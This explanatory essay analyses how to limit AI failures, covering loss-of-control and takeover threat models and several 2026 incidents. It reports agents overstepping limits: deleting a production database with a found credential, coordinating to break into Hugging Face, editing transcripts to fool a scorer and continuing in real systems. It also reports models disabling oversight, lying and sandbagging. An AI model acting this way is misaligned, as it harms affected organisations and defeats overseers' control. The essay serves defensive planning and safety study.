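These verdicts are judgements, and most of them reflect the surroundings as much as the failure. Deletion is the clearest example. In April 2026 an agent took nine seconds to wipe the live database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms, as Jacobs (2026) reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The first accounts described a permanent loss of about three months of records, but the company had its data back two days later, according to Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*. A television production seems to have fared worse. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks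 before release* describes a finished season wiped from a server and months of work lost. Nobody stopped either deletion in time, so the outcome depended on whether a usable copy survived.

The sector-wide outage is trivial to notice, and the deadline is how long users can manage without the model. A hospital may have weeks if its staff still know the manual procedure, but only hours if it has dismissed the people who knew it. The same outage can therefore change category over a few years even if the model stays the same.

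Whether the damage from an AI-enabled cyberattack can be bounded depends on the attack's scale. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real attacks. Stix and colleagues cite a 2011 United States government assessment that counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost a billion dollars or more, which they adjust to about $1.4 billion for inflation. That is a usable threshold for a serious AI failure, but it is far below an unrecoverable one. Stix and colleagues put the cost of human extinction at about $550 trillion, nearly 400,000 times as much. An attack that cuts off power to a large region for weeks is harder to classify, because repair crews also need electricity, fuel and telephones.

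The deadline for stopping an engineered pandemic is long, perhaps months, but detecting and stopping one also takes months. People have rebuilt after natural pandemics, but someone who designs a pathogen to do harm can avoid the features that made those survivable. Vaccines and protective equipment reduce the severity but don't guarantee a limit on it, so the main defense is prevention. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

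### Loss of control

A takeover is the extreme case of what researchers call *loss of control*. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, uses the term for situations in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This is much narrower than the everyday meaning. For example, Stix and colleagues discuss a coding system that wiped a production database after its users had told it to change nothing. This would count as loss of control under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct a model. It would not count under the 2025 edition of the report, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", because the users regained control easily. The 2025 wording left open whether a case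 would count if recovery was possible but extremely costly, and the 2026 wording includes such cases.

Experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. Some think extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of those abilities but not at the level required. Most of that year's agent incidents happened after this assessment.

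Economic cost is a poor way to sort loss of control scenarios. Stix and colleagues found 40 such scenarios in 130 works and could estimate the economic cost of only 12. They plotted those 12 by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, but used the same cost estimate for both because they had no separate measure of persistence. Their graph therefore shows how large the harms would be, but not which ones people could stop. Their top category, "strict" loss of control, also centres on extinction. A world in which everyone is alive but nobody can overrule the machines does not fit it well, although that loss is unrecoverable too.

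The distinction between costly and impossible recovery is more useful, and Gruetzemacher (2026) bases the framework in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* on it. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need plans to contain the system, remove the threat and rebuild, and he grades the containment measures by the severity of the incident. If regaining control would be impossible, only work done beforehand is useful, and part of that work is turning impossible cases into costly ones.

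He argues that security engineering can do this. Analysts would list the conditions under which people could still regain control, however capable the AI became, and engineers would then secure each condition with physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. In one example, robots stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation from infrastructure that people control, and the hardware enforces this so that software cannot override it. In another, every large power system keeps a physical shutdown that hacking cannot bypass, and restarting it takes two people who prove their identity in person. An AI system seeking control would then have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading people, which can fail or expose the attempt. In terms of the deadline, the power switch shortens *s* to the time it takes someone to reach it.

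This idea is sound because it doesn't require anyone to predict what a very capable system would do, but it doesn't give a planner enough to classify takeover as bounded. The list of conditions has to be complete, because an adversary needs only one route the analysts missed. Gruetzemacher says compiling it would take a large, continuing effort by experts, and that it is unclear which organisation could manage this. His examples also assume that currently secure systems would resist a superintelligent attacker. The people who hold the keys could still be persuaded or threatened. And if every robot in a country needs permission from one authorisation service, an outage of that service stops them all.

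The framework also leaves out detection, the first of the three questions. A power switch only helps if someone knows when to use it. Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic incidents may be easier to detect than small ones. This is plausible for a system openly seizing infrastructure, but much less so for one waiting for a chance to act.

An "extremely costly" case is not necessarily recoverable either. The most drastic containment Gruetzemacher describes, an emergency shutdown of power and production, could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. Civilisation might collapse even if people regained control of the machines. He therefore proposes a second kind of preparation, such as food reserves and backup power, to make a shutdown survivable. He adds that leaders who expect to survive a shutdown are more likely to order one in time. So an impossible case counts as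 bounded only once people can regain control and can survive doing so.

Each measure can still be useful. A utility can test a physical shutdown in a drill, and every route that engineers close removes some of the ways a failure could become unrecoverable. But closing a hundred routes does not show that no others exist.

### Losing authority without an event

People could also lose authority over their future without any system attacking them. In what Gruetzemacher calls slow capture, institutions come to depend on AI in critical sectors over years, people lose the skills to do the work, and oversight weakens until nobody has meaningful control. Others call it gradual disempowerment. It is easy to overlook because risk assessments focus on incidents. Bengio and colleagues call it passive loss of control and leave it out of their chapter on loss of control, though they cover parts of it under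 risks to human autonomy. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method, which needs an outcome whose cost they can estimate.

The evidence so far concerns individuals. One clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that within a few months of starting to use AI, doctors became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they already viewed AI favourably. These findings show how dependence on AI might begin, but not that whole professions lose their skills for good or that institutions can't reverse course.

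The failure occurs when no person or institution can overrule or replace the system, so dependence alone is also the wrong thing to measure. Modern societies cannot function without electricity, but few people would say that this has cost them their authority, because governments can still decide who runs the grid and on what terms. Lost skills matter because they make the system harder to replace.

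The three questions still work if the planner applies them to one delegated function at a time, such as deciding who receives a disability benefit or balancing a regional power grid. Because there is no event to notice, someone has to check each function once a year, asking who can overrule the system, how often they have done so, and how long it would take to replace it. Stopping depends on legal power and on competition, since an agency or firm that takes a function back may fall behind rivals that don't. Restoring depends on whether trained staff, records and a working alternative still exist.

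Gruetzemacher classes gradual disempowerment as accidental loss of control, and for accidents he recommends circuit breakers, which automatically halt activity that crosses a preset limit. These suit fast chain reactions among AI systems, like a stock market crash that develops within minutes. They work poorly against gradual disempowerment because no reading suddenly jumps, and because cutting off a system that nobody can do without causes the harm the breaker is meant to prevent. Regular exercises in which staff run the function without the AI would fit better, as would delegations to AI that lapse unless someone renews them.

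The hardest part is knowing when a society can no longer recover, because daily life may look the same before and after that point. There was no obvious warning in Lake Michigan's trout fishery either. A planner who can't find that point can still make it a rule to treat the loss of a function as unbounded unless someone has shown within the past few years that people can take the function back in an acceptable time.

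### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that no strategy of surviving failures and learning from them can work for the most important AI failure. He and Nate Soares make the case at length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Kraus (2025) reviews in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The book is about artificial superintelligence, a system smarter than humanity collectively.

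Yudkowsky considers the point at which an AI system first becomes able to kill everyone if it tries. He argues that developers must learn how to control such a system by studying ones that lack this ability, because a failed experiment with a lethal system would leave nobody to learn from it. Their methods therefore have to carry over from safe conditions to lethal ones on the first attempt.

He argues that the methods are likely to fail because the dangerous system will have abilities that the earlier ones lacked and will be in a different situation. A weaker system that reasons well can work out that a rebellion would fail, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it could win.

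NASA lost its Mars Observer probe in 1993 despite careful preparation, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve and built up over the 11-month flight, which ground tests had not reproduced. NASA understood the physics and had flown many earlier probes, and it could build another one after the loss.

Yudkowsky claims that weaker systems are unlikely to teach people enough, not that they teach nothing, so replies that merely list things we could learn from them don't address this claim. His argument also doesn't require the takeover to be instantaneous. In 1940 the German army took days to cross the Ardennes forest, on a stretch of the border that France's main fortifications did not cover. France could watch the advance, but it couldn't build new fortifications in time. In the terms used above, *D*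 was days and *s* was years.

If he is right, the answers to all three questions are bad for a takeover, and severity limits are irrelevant. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore propose an international treaty to stop any research that could lead to superintelligence.

Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* examines when this argument applies. It argues that having no second chance is dangerous when there is a substantial chance of failure and no lower-stakes setting similar enough to learn from. Drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water could be poisoned, but people do it calmly because poison is very unlikely. People landed on the Moon at the first try because they could learn from similar settings where the stakes were lower.

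Carlsmith ties the critical try to a *decisive strategic advantage*, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to. Once AI systems have that ability, their limitations no longer protect people, and safety depends on what the systems choose to do. AI systems could gain this ability in four ways.

One agent might be able to take over alone, which Carlsmith calls a unilateral advantage. Many accounts of AI catastrophe describe this case, and it is the most avoidable of the four. If power stays widely distributed and defences keep improving, a lone agent that attempts a takeover will lose, and people can recover and study what happened. Keeping the world strong relative to any one system becomes difficult if an agent can gain power very quickly by copying or improving itself, or if it starts far ahead of everything else.

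Several agents might instead be able to take over by working together. Defending against a superintelligent hacker may require superintelligent cybersecurity, and overseeing an assistant that no human understands may require another AI system. But the more the world relies on AI agents to keep any one of them in check, the more power those agents hold collectively. Carlsmith suggests, where possible, using AI tools that do not act as agents, using technology whose workings people can verify, and denying agents any private channel for coordinating. He still thinks some group of agents will probably be able to take over eventually if development continues unabated.

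Agents could also disempower humanity without coordinating, if enough of them sought power within the same short period. A war or natural disaster might make such attempts more promising for many agents at once, and one visible attempt might prompt others. Blocking communication does not prevent this. In the last of Carlsmith's four cases, the attempts are spread over a long period, which is easier to survive. If two agents escape six months apart, humans may regain full control in between, but not if the escapes are days apart. As with recovery time, repairs have to finish faster than new failures arrive.

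Keeping the world strong relative to any single system therefore removes one kind of critical try and leaves three others. We would then rely on many systems not going wrong together, instead of on one system having good motives. That is safer if the systems are really different, but systems from two or three developers who use similar training methods may share the same flaw.

### Evidence for and against a single try

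Yudkowsky's argument depends on AI capabilities growing quickly relative to the time people need to correct mistakes. Kraus questions whether there will be a clean break between systems weak enough to study and the first one that could be a point of no return. Without a sudden jump, the first dangerous system would closely resemble the last safe one, so most lessons should carry over. Others, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI's effects to arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

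Bengio and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. This steady growth is evidence against a sudden leap, but it is fast enough to leave little time to learn from each failure.

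Yudkowsky's position on this point would be weaker if, over many generations, each system were only slightly stronger than the last and defenders had it as early as attackers did. Carlsmith's hope for a balanced world would be less plausible if one developer's systems pulled far ahead of all others, or if a system began improving itself faster than anyone else could respond. It would also be less plausible if defenders in realistic exercises, using the tools that most organisations have, regularly failed to contain the strongest available agent.

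The other disagreement is about how well lessons transfer. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Some models scored lower than usual on capability tests when they had information that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models now regularly recognise that they are being tested. These findings support Yudkowsky's claim that good behaviour under observation is weak evidence. But the models were too weak to get far with these behaviours, and they usually failed in basic ways or were caught. That supports Carlsmith's view that people can learn from failures that are not existential. Training against such behaviour has reduced but not eliminated it, and penalising it can instead produce outputs that evade the monitors.

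A developer could directly test whether safety methods transfer between generations of models by taking a method designed for one generation, publishing a prediction of how well it will work on the next, and measuring the result without adjusting the method. Accurate predictions over several generations, including some in which models gained new abilities to deceive, would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view. If the method needed repair after every release, that would be evidence against Kraus and Carlsmith's views.

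Neither side can be completely refuted this way. Yudkowsky could accept ten successful predictions and reply that none involved a system able to win. His near certainty is hard to justify because it rests on a step nobody has observed, but that step could still be as bad as he thinks. The opposite view has a similar weakness. A capable system that expects a takeover to fail has no reason to attempt one, so a decade without an attempt could mean that the systems were trustworthy or that they were waiting for a better chance.

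Until there is better evidence, planners should keep takeover among the failures that only prevention can handle, while recognising that distributing power might make some attempts recoverable. If there is one critical try and it has a 10 per cent chance of failing, handling other failures better cannot raise the chance of survival above 90 per cent.

It is also optimistic to assume there will be only one critical try. Carlsmith notes that people may get the first one right and then build an even more powerful system. Stix and colleagues expect that society will eventually enter a lasting state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have enough access and capability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. They argue that simple malfunctions could be the trigger even if researchers learn to give AI systems the right goals. Twenty critical tries with a 1 per cent chance of failure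 each add up to an 18 per cent chance of losing everything, and under permanent exposure that chance keeps rising as the tries continue.

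## Limiting the damage one failure can do

A failure stays bounded only as long as the system behind it can't damage more than society can repair. The *blast radius* of a failure is everything it can reach and damage before something stops it, and two quantities cap it. One is the system's *reach*, the total value of everything it could damage. The other is the damage it has time to do, which depends on how fast it acts, how much harm each action does and how long people take to halt it. The harm can't exceed either quantity, so

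harm ≤ the smaller of reach and (actions a second × harm per action × time to halt)

Suppose an online shop's refund agent starts paying refunds that nobody is owed, 50 a second at $200 each, and staff stop it after ten minutes. By then it has paid 30,000 refunds, worth $6 million. If the agent can draw only on an account that holds $250,000, the account is empty after 25 seconds and the shop loses no more than that. The table compares this cap with two other limits, assuming the shop has enough money to cover the larger losses.

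| Limit | Loss if halted after ten minutes | Loss if halted after a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | $864 million |
| At most $20 a refund | $600,000 | $86 million |
| At most one refund a second | $120,000 | $17 million |
| Account holds at most $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

Slowing the agent works better than capping the account if staff react within ten minutes, and far worse if they take a day. The account cap is the only limit in the table that works even if nobody notices the failure.

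Real failures are more complicated than the refund example. When a single action can do all the damage, only reach matters, not speed or reaction time. An action can also keep doing harm after the system has stopped, as when someone downloads a harmful file that an agent published an hour earlier, so the harm per action has to include everything that follows from it. Reach can grow during a failure, because a system that obtains a password can reach whatever the password opens. When many agents fail together, their speeds add up and each can use what the others have found. For an engineered pathogen, reach is the whole population, so the formula gives no useful cap on the damage.

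### Permissions and compartments

The most direct way to limit how far a failure can spread is to give a system access only to what its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. In *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* (2026), Troy Leach, chief strategy officer of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends treating agents as strictly as staff with privileged access. Each agent would have its own identity, credentials that soon expire, tools restricted to its job and a limit on its transactions. Leach cites a 2026 survey by the alliance in which 68 per cent of respondents could not clearly tell human activity from agent activity. A firm that cannot tell them apart can hardly check whether its agents' permissions are narrow enough.

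An agent with narrow permissions has to stop and ask whenever a task needs access nobody foresaw, and someone has to be there to answer. Broad access avoids these interruptions, which is probably why firms grant it so readily.

A list of permissions also shows only the access its owner meant to grant. In the incidents described below, agents found and used credentials that nobody had meant to give them. Least privilege therefore includes removing unused passwords and access keys from every place an agent can read, and giving the remaining ones as little access as possible.

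Compartments limit how far a failure can spread, whichever system started it. They work like the barriers in the mite experiment that Holling described. Suppose a company divides $5 million of data and equipment equally among 20 compartments. A failure that stays in one compartment costs at most $250,000. If the walls fail in one incident out of 20 and everything is lost, the average loss per incident is up to about $490,000, and more than half of that comes from the incidents in which the walls fail.

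Separation costs money because each compartment needs its own copy of things they could otherwise share. It also makes work across compartments harder. Companies usually compromise by letting the compartments share a few services, such as one that installs software or checks identities, but a flaw in a shared service can let one failure reach every compartment.

### Speed limits, delays and approval

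Rate limits cap the number of actions in a given time, and spending limits cap their total cost. These limits slow work down. A job of 180,000 actions takes an hour at 50 actions a second and 50 hours at one a second. This matters because, as Jackson observes, many of the most valuable uses of AI depend on speed.

A limit on each agent may do little if there are many agents. If 700 agents can each spend $1,000, they can spend $700,000 together, and any of them may be able to start more agents. Limiting the thing at risk is safer. For example, an account can be set to pay out at most a fixed sum each hour, no matter who requests the money. Neither kind of limit helps when a single action is enough to do the damage.

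For such actions a company can impose a delay or require a person's approval. A delay gives people time to undo a mistake. If a deletion takes effect two days after the command, staff have two days to notice and cancel it. Delaying deletions mainly requires extra storage, but delaying payments or medical orders does harm. A delay helps only if someone checks the queue of pending actions.

Human approval works only if the actions that require it are rare. An agent that takes 50 actions a second takes 180,000 an hour. If one action in a hundred needs approval, a person would have to judge 1,800 requests an hour, and in practice would approve them unread. If one in ten thousand needs approval, there are 18 requests an hour, and a careful person could consider each one.

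The approval also has to come through a channel the agents can't write to. During the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems, noting in its recorded reasoning that the task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

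### Staged release and circuit breakers

Staged release limits how many people and systems a new model can affect at first. If a company gives a new agent to 1 per cent of its customers for a month, exposure that month is about 1 per cent of what a full release would cause, and the company learns from any failures that appear. The other customers wait a month for the benefits. Small stages can miss failures that appear only at scale, including failures that involve many agents interacting.

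A staged rollout can also miss a gradual loss of accuracy. In *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, describes a model that decides on credit applications while its firm slowly moves into a new group of customers. The model answers every application on time, but its decisions get steadily worse. A first stage made up of the old customers would not have revealed the problem. Shelby adds that when a firm lets an AI component act autonomously, its errors spread at machine speed and widen the damage before a person can step in.

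Stock markets already use circuit breakers, the automatic halts that Gruetzemacher recommends for accidents. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent, except late in the day. At 20 per cent it stops until the next day. Exchanges used the 7 per cent halt four times in March 2020. A halt gives people time to think, but it doesn't fix whatever made prices fall, and it prevents investors from trading when some of them most want to.

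In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so that if the power fails the rods drop and stop the chain reaction. Engineers call this kind of design *fail-safe*. An AI system could be fail-safe too if it stopped whenever its monitoring stopped, though any fault in the monitoring would then also interrupt useful work. Stopping isn't always enough. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed after the earthquake, but they still gave off heat, and their cores melted after the tsunami knocked out the cooling.

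Circuit breakers for AI have to measure something that the failure changes. Requests per second would reveal the runaway refund agent but not the credit model. Shelby proposes deciding in advance how inaccurate a model may become before the firm treats the service as failed, and measuring accuracy as well as uptime. Accuracy is harder to measure, because a lender may not learn for years which loans were good.

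Kill switches also have to work. Several heads of security told Leach that when they tested one, they found AI services they couldn't stop immediately and had to isolate in a series of steps. A firm that first discovers this during an incident will take longer to stop the service than it planned.

A breaker that is too sensitive can lead staff to dismiss real alarms. If a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and the breaker wrongly halts one in a thousand, staff face 100 false alarms a day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports a similar case in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Automated monitors flagged some flawed training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

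### One call, nine seconds

In the PocketOS deletion, the damage depended only on what the agent could reach. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote that the agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the company's hosting provider. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent hit a credential problem during a routine task, searched local files for another credential, and found an access key with much broader powers than the task required. Railway's system carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.

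A rate limit would not have helped because there was only one action. A kill switch would not have helped either, since hardly anyone could understand and respond to an alert in nine seconds. A key with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, leaving an unfinished task and a question for a developer. A delay would have made the deletion reversible, and Railway added one afterwards.

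Written rules didn't stop the agent. Crane published the agent's own explanation, which listed the safety rules it had broken. An instruction may make failures rarer, but it doesn't limit the damage from one, because it relies on the failing system to obey it.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* blamed the host for multiplying the agent's mistake. The harm to PocketOS's customers was considerable even though the data came back. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports more than 30 hours of disruption, and Crane says some of the rental firms he serves cannot operate without his software. The host limited the harm by recovering data that PocketOS thought was gone, but PocketOS had not planned on this recovery and could not have counted on it.

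Michael Vallas, field chief technology officer of the security firm Goldilock Secure, concludes that software guardrails alone cannot contain an agent, and that companies should be able to physically disconnect critical systems when an alert comes in. He works for a vendor. His remedy fits this case only in part, because disconnecting a database after an alert doesn't help if the deletion is already over. His advice to keep the backups behind hardware that software commands can't override would have helped, because that limit on the agent's reach is in place before anything goes wrong.

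### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran each agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. To measure what the models could do without them, it switched off some of the safeguards that protect its commercial products. The agents were supposed to work alone and without open access to the internet, but from July 8 many of them worked with other agents and reached the open internet.

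*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Many had tasks that could not be solved as set, and they were looking for a way to cheat. The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They were mistaken about the scorer, and by OpenAI's account the attack did not improve their scores.

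The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Other developers build on what Hugging Face hosts, so tampering with its public models could have harmed thousands of them too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of such tampering and said its published software packages were clean, although the company was still assessing the damage when it published the disclosure on July 16.

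The harm was limited partly by accident. By the morning of July 12, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply. OpenAI had set a budget for each run for testing purposes, but the budget also limited the attack. OpenAI also found that agents with extremely large reasoning allowances did most of the damage. A smaller allowance would probably have contained the incident earlier, but it would also have made the test less informative, because some abilities show up only after long effort.

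Hugging Face's own defences helped limit the damage. Its monitoring detected the intrusion, and staff closed the routes the agents had used, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Some of the agents' requests for wider access inside its systems failed. The agents' activity was already falling as runs ended, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to the response.

The agents' narrow goal also helped limit the damage. They were seeking information about a test, whereas a human attacker with the same access might have tried to sell data or plant harmful code. Some agents refused to take part on ethical grounds, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 on the message board during the attack quickly joined. Too few refused for refusals to be relied on as a limit.

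OpenAI's isolation did not limit the harm because the sandboxes all shared an internal service for installing software, which many tasks require. The agents used this service both to communicate and to reach the internet. It had flaws that neither OpenAI nor its supplier knew about.

OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents earlier. An internal team noticed unapproved messages and internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced the activity to the test, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. The agents caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI repaired and rebuilt the shared service and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were online again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported these as signs the company missed or failed to act on.

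The alert that led to a halt came on July 19, eleven days after the agents got back online and six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then agents had also gained administrator control over one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work with the family of research models most responsible, but it found one more version running on July 29.

OpenAI already used monitors elsewhere to check agents' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible but somewhat flattering, because OpenAI improved its monitors knowing how this incident had happened, and the next one may look different. An alert also shortens the time to halt only if someone responds by stopping the system, and in June people had the alert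 and let the test continue.

Monitoring that depends on records is also weaker if agents can alter them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. All the changes they saw were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scorer, not people, but such changes could also fool a circuit breaker that reads the records. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the material and warn that errors probably remain.

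### Anthropic's three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open, so they reached these systems without breaking out of their test environment. They mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise.

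At one organisation, models in four runs extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In each run, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. A second model published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

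The registry's automatic security checks were the clearest case of a severity limit that worked, removing the package after about an hour. Anthropic had no comparable check. The office of U.S. Rep. Casar noted in a letter to the company that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 hadn't noticed either.

The third model's decision to stop is welcome, but it does not count as another limit, because a planner who relied on it would be relying on the system whose failure the limit is there to contain. The model also went further than Anthropic wanted before it stopped. Anthropic points out that it was the newest of the three models, but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

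Two ordinary measures would probably have reduced the harm. A list of permitted addresses would have confined the models to the exercise regardless of their instructions. A cap on the number of different machines a run could contact might have halted the model that scanned 9,000 of them. Both would make some tests less realistic, and a few tests need the open internet. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Both developers then paused some of their work and tightened their rules.

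On September 9 Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, which its first review had missed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company had since extended its search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. Anthropic also said that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, so safeguards that depended on predicting which models would misbehave would not have limited the harm.

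### When the limit itself fails

Suppose a limit fails to contain a fraction *c* of the failures that would otherwise be unrecoverable, and makes the rest recoverable. The yearly hazard then falls from *fq* to *cfq*. In the earlier example with a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century, the limit raises that chance to 61 per cent if it fails half the time, 82 per cent if it fails one time in five and 95 per cent if it fails one time in twenty.

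Halving *c* reduces the hazard as much as preventing half of all serious failures. Lowering *c* is itself preventive work. Someone has to check that a connection is closed before each test, try the kill switch before it is needed, and make sure nobody widens an access key's permissions for convenience and forgets about it. A fire code that requires seals does not protect a building whose owner is exempt, as in Binghamton. Under permanent exposure this work never ends, because the hazard stays constant if *c* holds steady above zero.

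With AI, *c* also depends on how many times a system tries to get past the limit. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a gap and 10,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 per cent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and those on the message board could share what they found, so hundreds could use a gap that one of them discovered. Human intruders are fewer and get tired, so planners who estimate *c* from their record will probably set it too low.

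Known incidents are a poor basis for estimating *c* because people mostly hear about the ones in which a limit failed. A developer who wants the true fraction must also count the attempts that its limits stopped. Anthropic took a step in this direction when it later reviewed its recent internal tests. It found no case of a model breaking through the company's own sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems, but it did find configuration mistakes that models had used.

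Unlike the share of failures that are unrecoverable, *c* can be tested without risking a catastrophe. A developer can have a capable model repeatedly attack a copy of the limit inside a second sealed environment, under close supervision. If the limit holds in 300 independent tests, *c* is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, provided that real incidents resemble the tests. They may not. A more capable model may find a gap that its predecessor missed, so the count has to start again with each generation. A model that is waiting for a better chance could also do badly in the tests on purpose.

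Adding a second limit can reduce the risk. If each of two limits fails one time in ten and the failures are unrelated, both fail one time in a hundred. OpenAI's technical report similarly concludes from the attack that no single control is fully reliable and that each purpose needs several overlapping, independent controls. Independence is hard to achieve. In July, the barriers between OpenAI's agents and the barrier between those agents and the internet depended on the same software service.

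## Removing single points of failure and adding independent backups

An AI failure can do great harm by stopping something people need. A *single point of failure* is a component whose loss alone stops the whole system, and AI adds new ones whenever services that used to run separately come to rely on the same model. TechRadar's *How to build enterprise resilience in the face of growing AI risk* cites an analysis of nearly 178,000 public technology incidents in which AI-related ones made up more than a tenth of reported outages, about six times the 2023 rate. The article's writer works for a company that sells resilience software, and part of the rise must reflect that more firms use AI, but more services do now stop when a model stops working.

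### Mapping what depends on what

A hospital looking for its single points of failure can begin by listing the functions it can't do without. For each one, staff trace everything it uses: AI models, the cloud region (the group of data centres) where they run, chips, the identity service that logs people and software in, and people with particular skills. Then they cross out one item at a time on paper and record what stops and how long patients could wait for it. For an imaginary hospital that uses AI to check prescriptions and read scans, the result might look like this:

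| Item lost | Prescription checks | Scan reading | Emergency admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Pharmacists check by hand | Urgent scans only | Continue |
| Cloud region | Stop, since the drug records are there | Stop | Continue on paper |
| Identity service | Stop, since nobody can log in | Stop | Continue on paper |
| Supply of new chips | Continue until equipment wears out | Continue until equipment wears out | Continue |
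| Staff who can work without AI | Continue | Continue | Continue |

The identity service matters more to this hospital than the model does, although few people would think of it as an AI risk. Chip supply matters least in the short run because installed chips keep working. Governments may even want chip manufacturing to stay concentrated, since controls on who gets advanced AI depend on that concentration.

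The last row is misleading. Losing the staff who can work by hand stops nothing on the day they leave, so the exercise shows no effect. But without them, "pharmacists check by hand" in the top row becomes "stop". Whenever the exercise relies on a backup, staff should cross out the backup too and recheck the table.

Shelby sorts each dependency by what would happen without it. It is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model or provider in acceptable time, *degradable* if the service could fall back on a slower or simpler path, and *irreducible* if the service would stop. The list of dependencies is often incomplete, because AI may be built into a supplier's product or adopted by a team that never registers it. It helps to ask suppliers which models they use and to check which outside addresses the firm's computers contact. Minor uses may also add up. Shelby describes a firm in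 which one provider supports a customer assistant, some office tools and the analysis of new customers' documents. None of these may be critical alone, but all of them would fail together if the provider did.

### Surviving any single loss

Electricity grid operators must run the grid so that it keeps working after the sudden loss of any one line, transformer or power station. Engineers call this the N−1 rule, for a system of N components minus one. After a loss, operators have to rearrange the flows promptly so that the grid can survive another. In August 2003 the alarm software in an Ohio control room failed without the operators knowing. They didn't notice they were losing lines, so they didn't rearrange the flows, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

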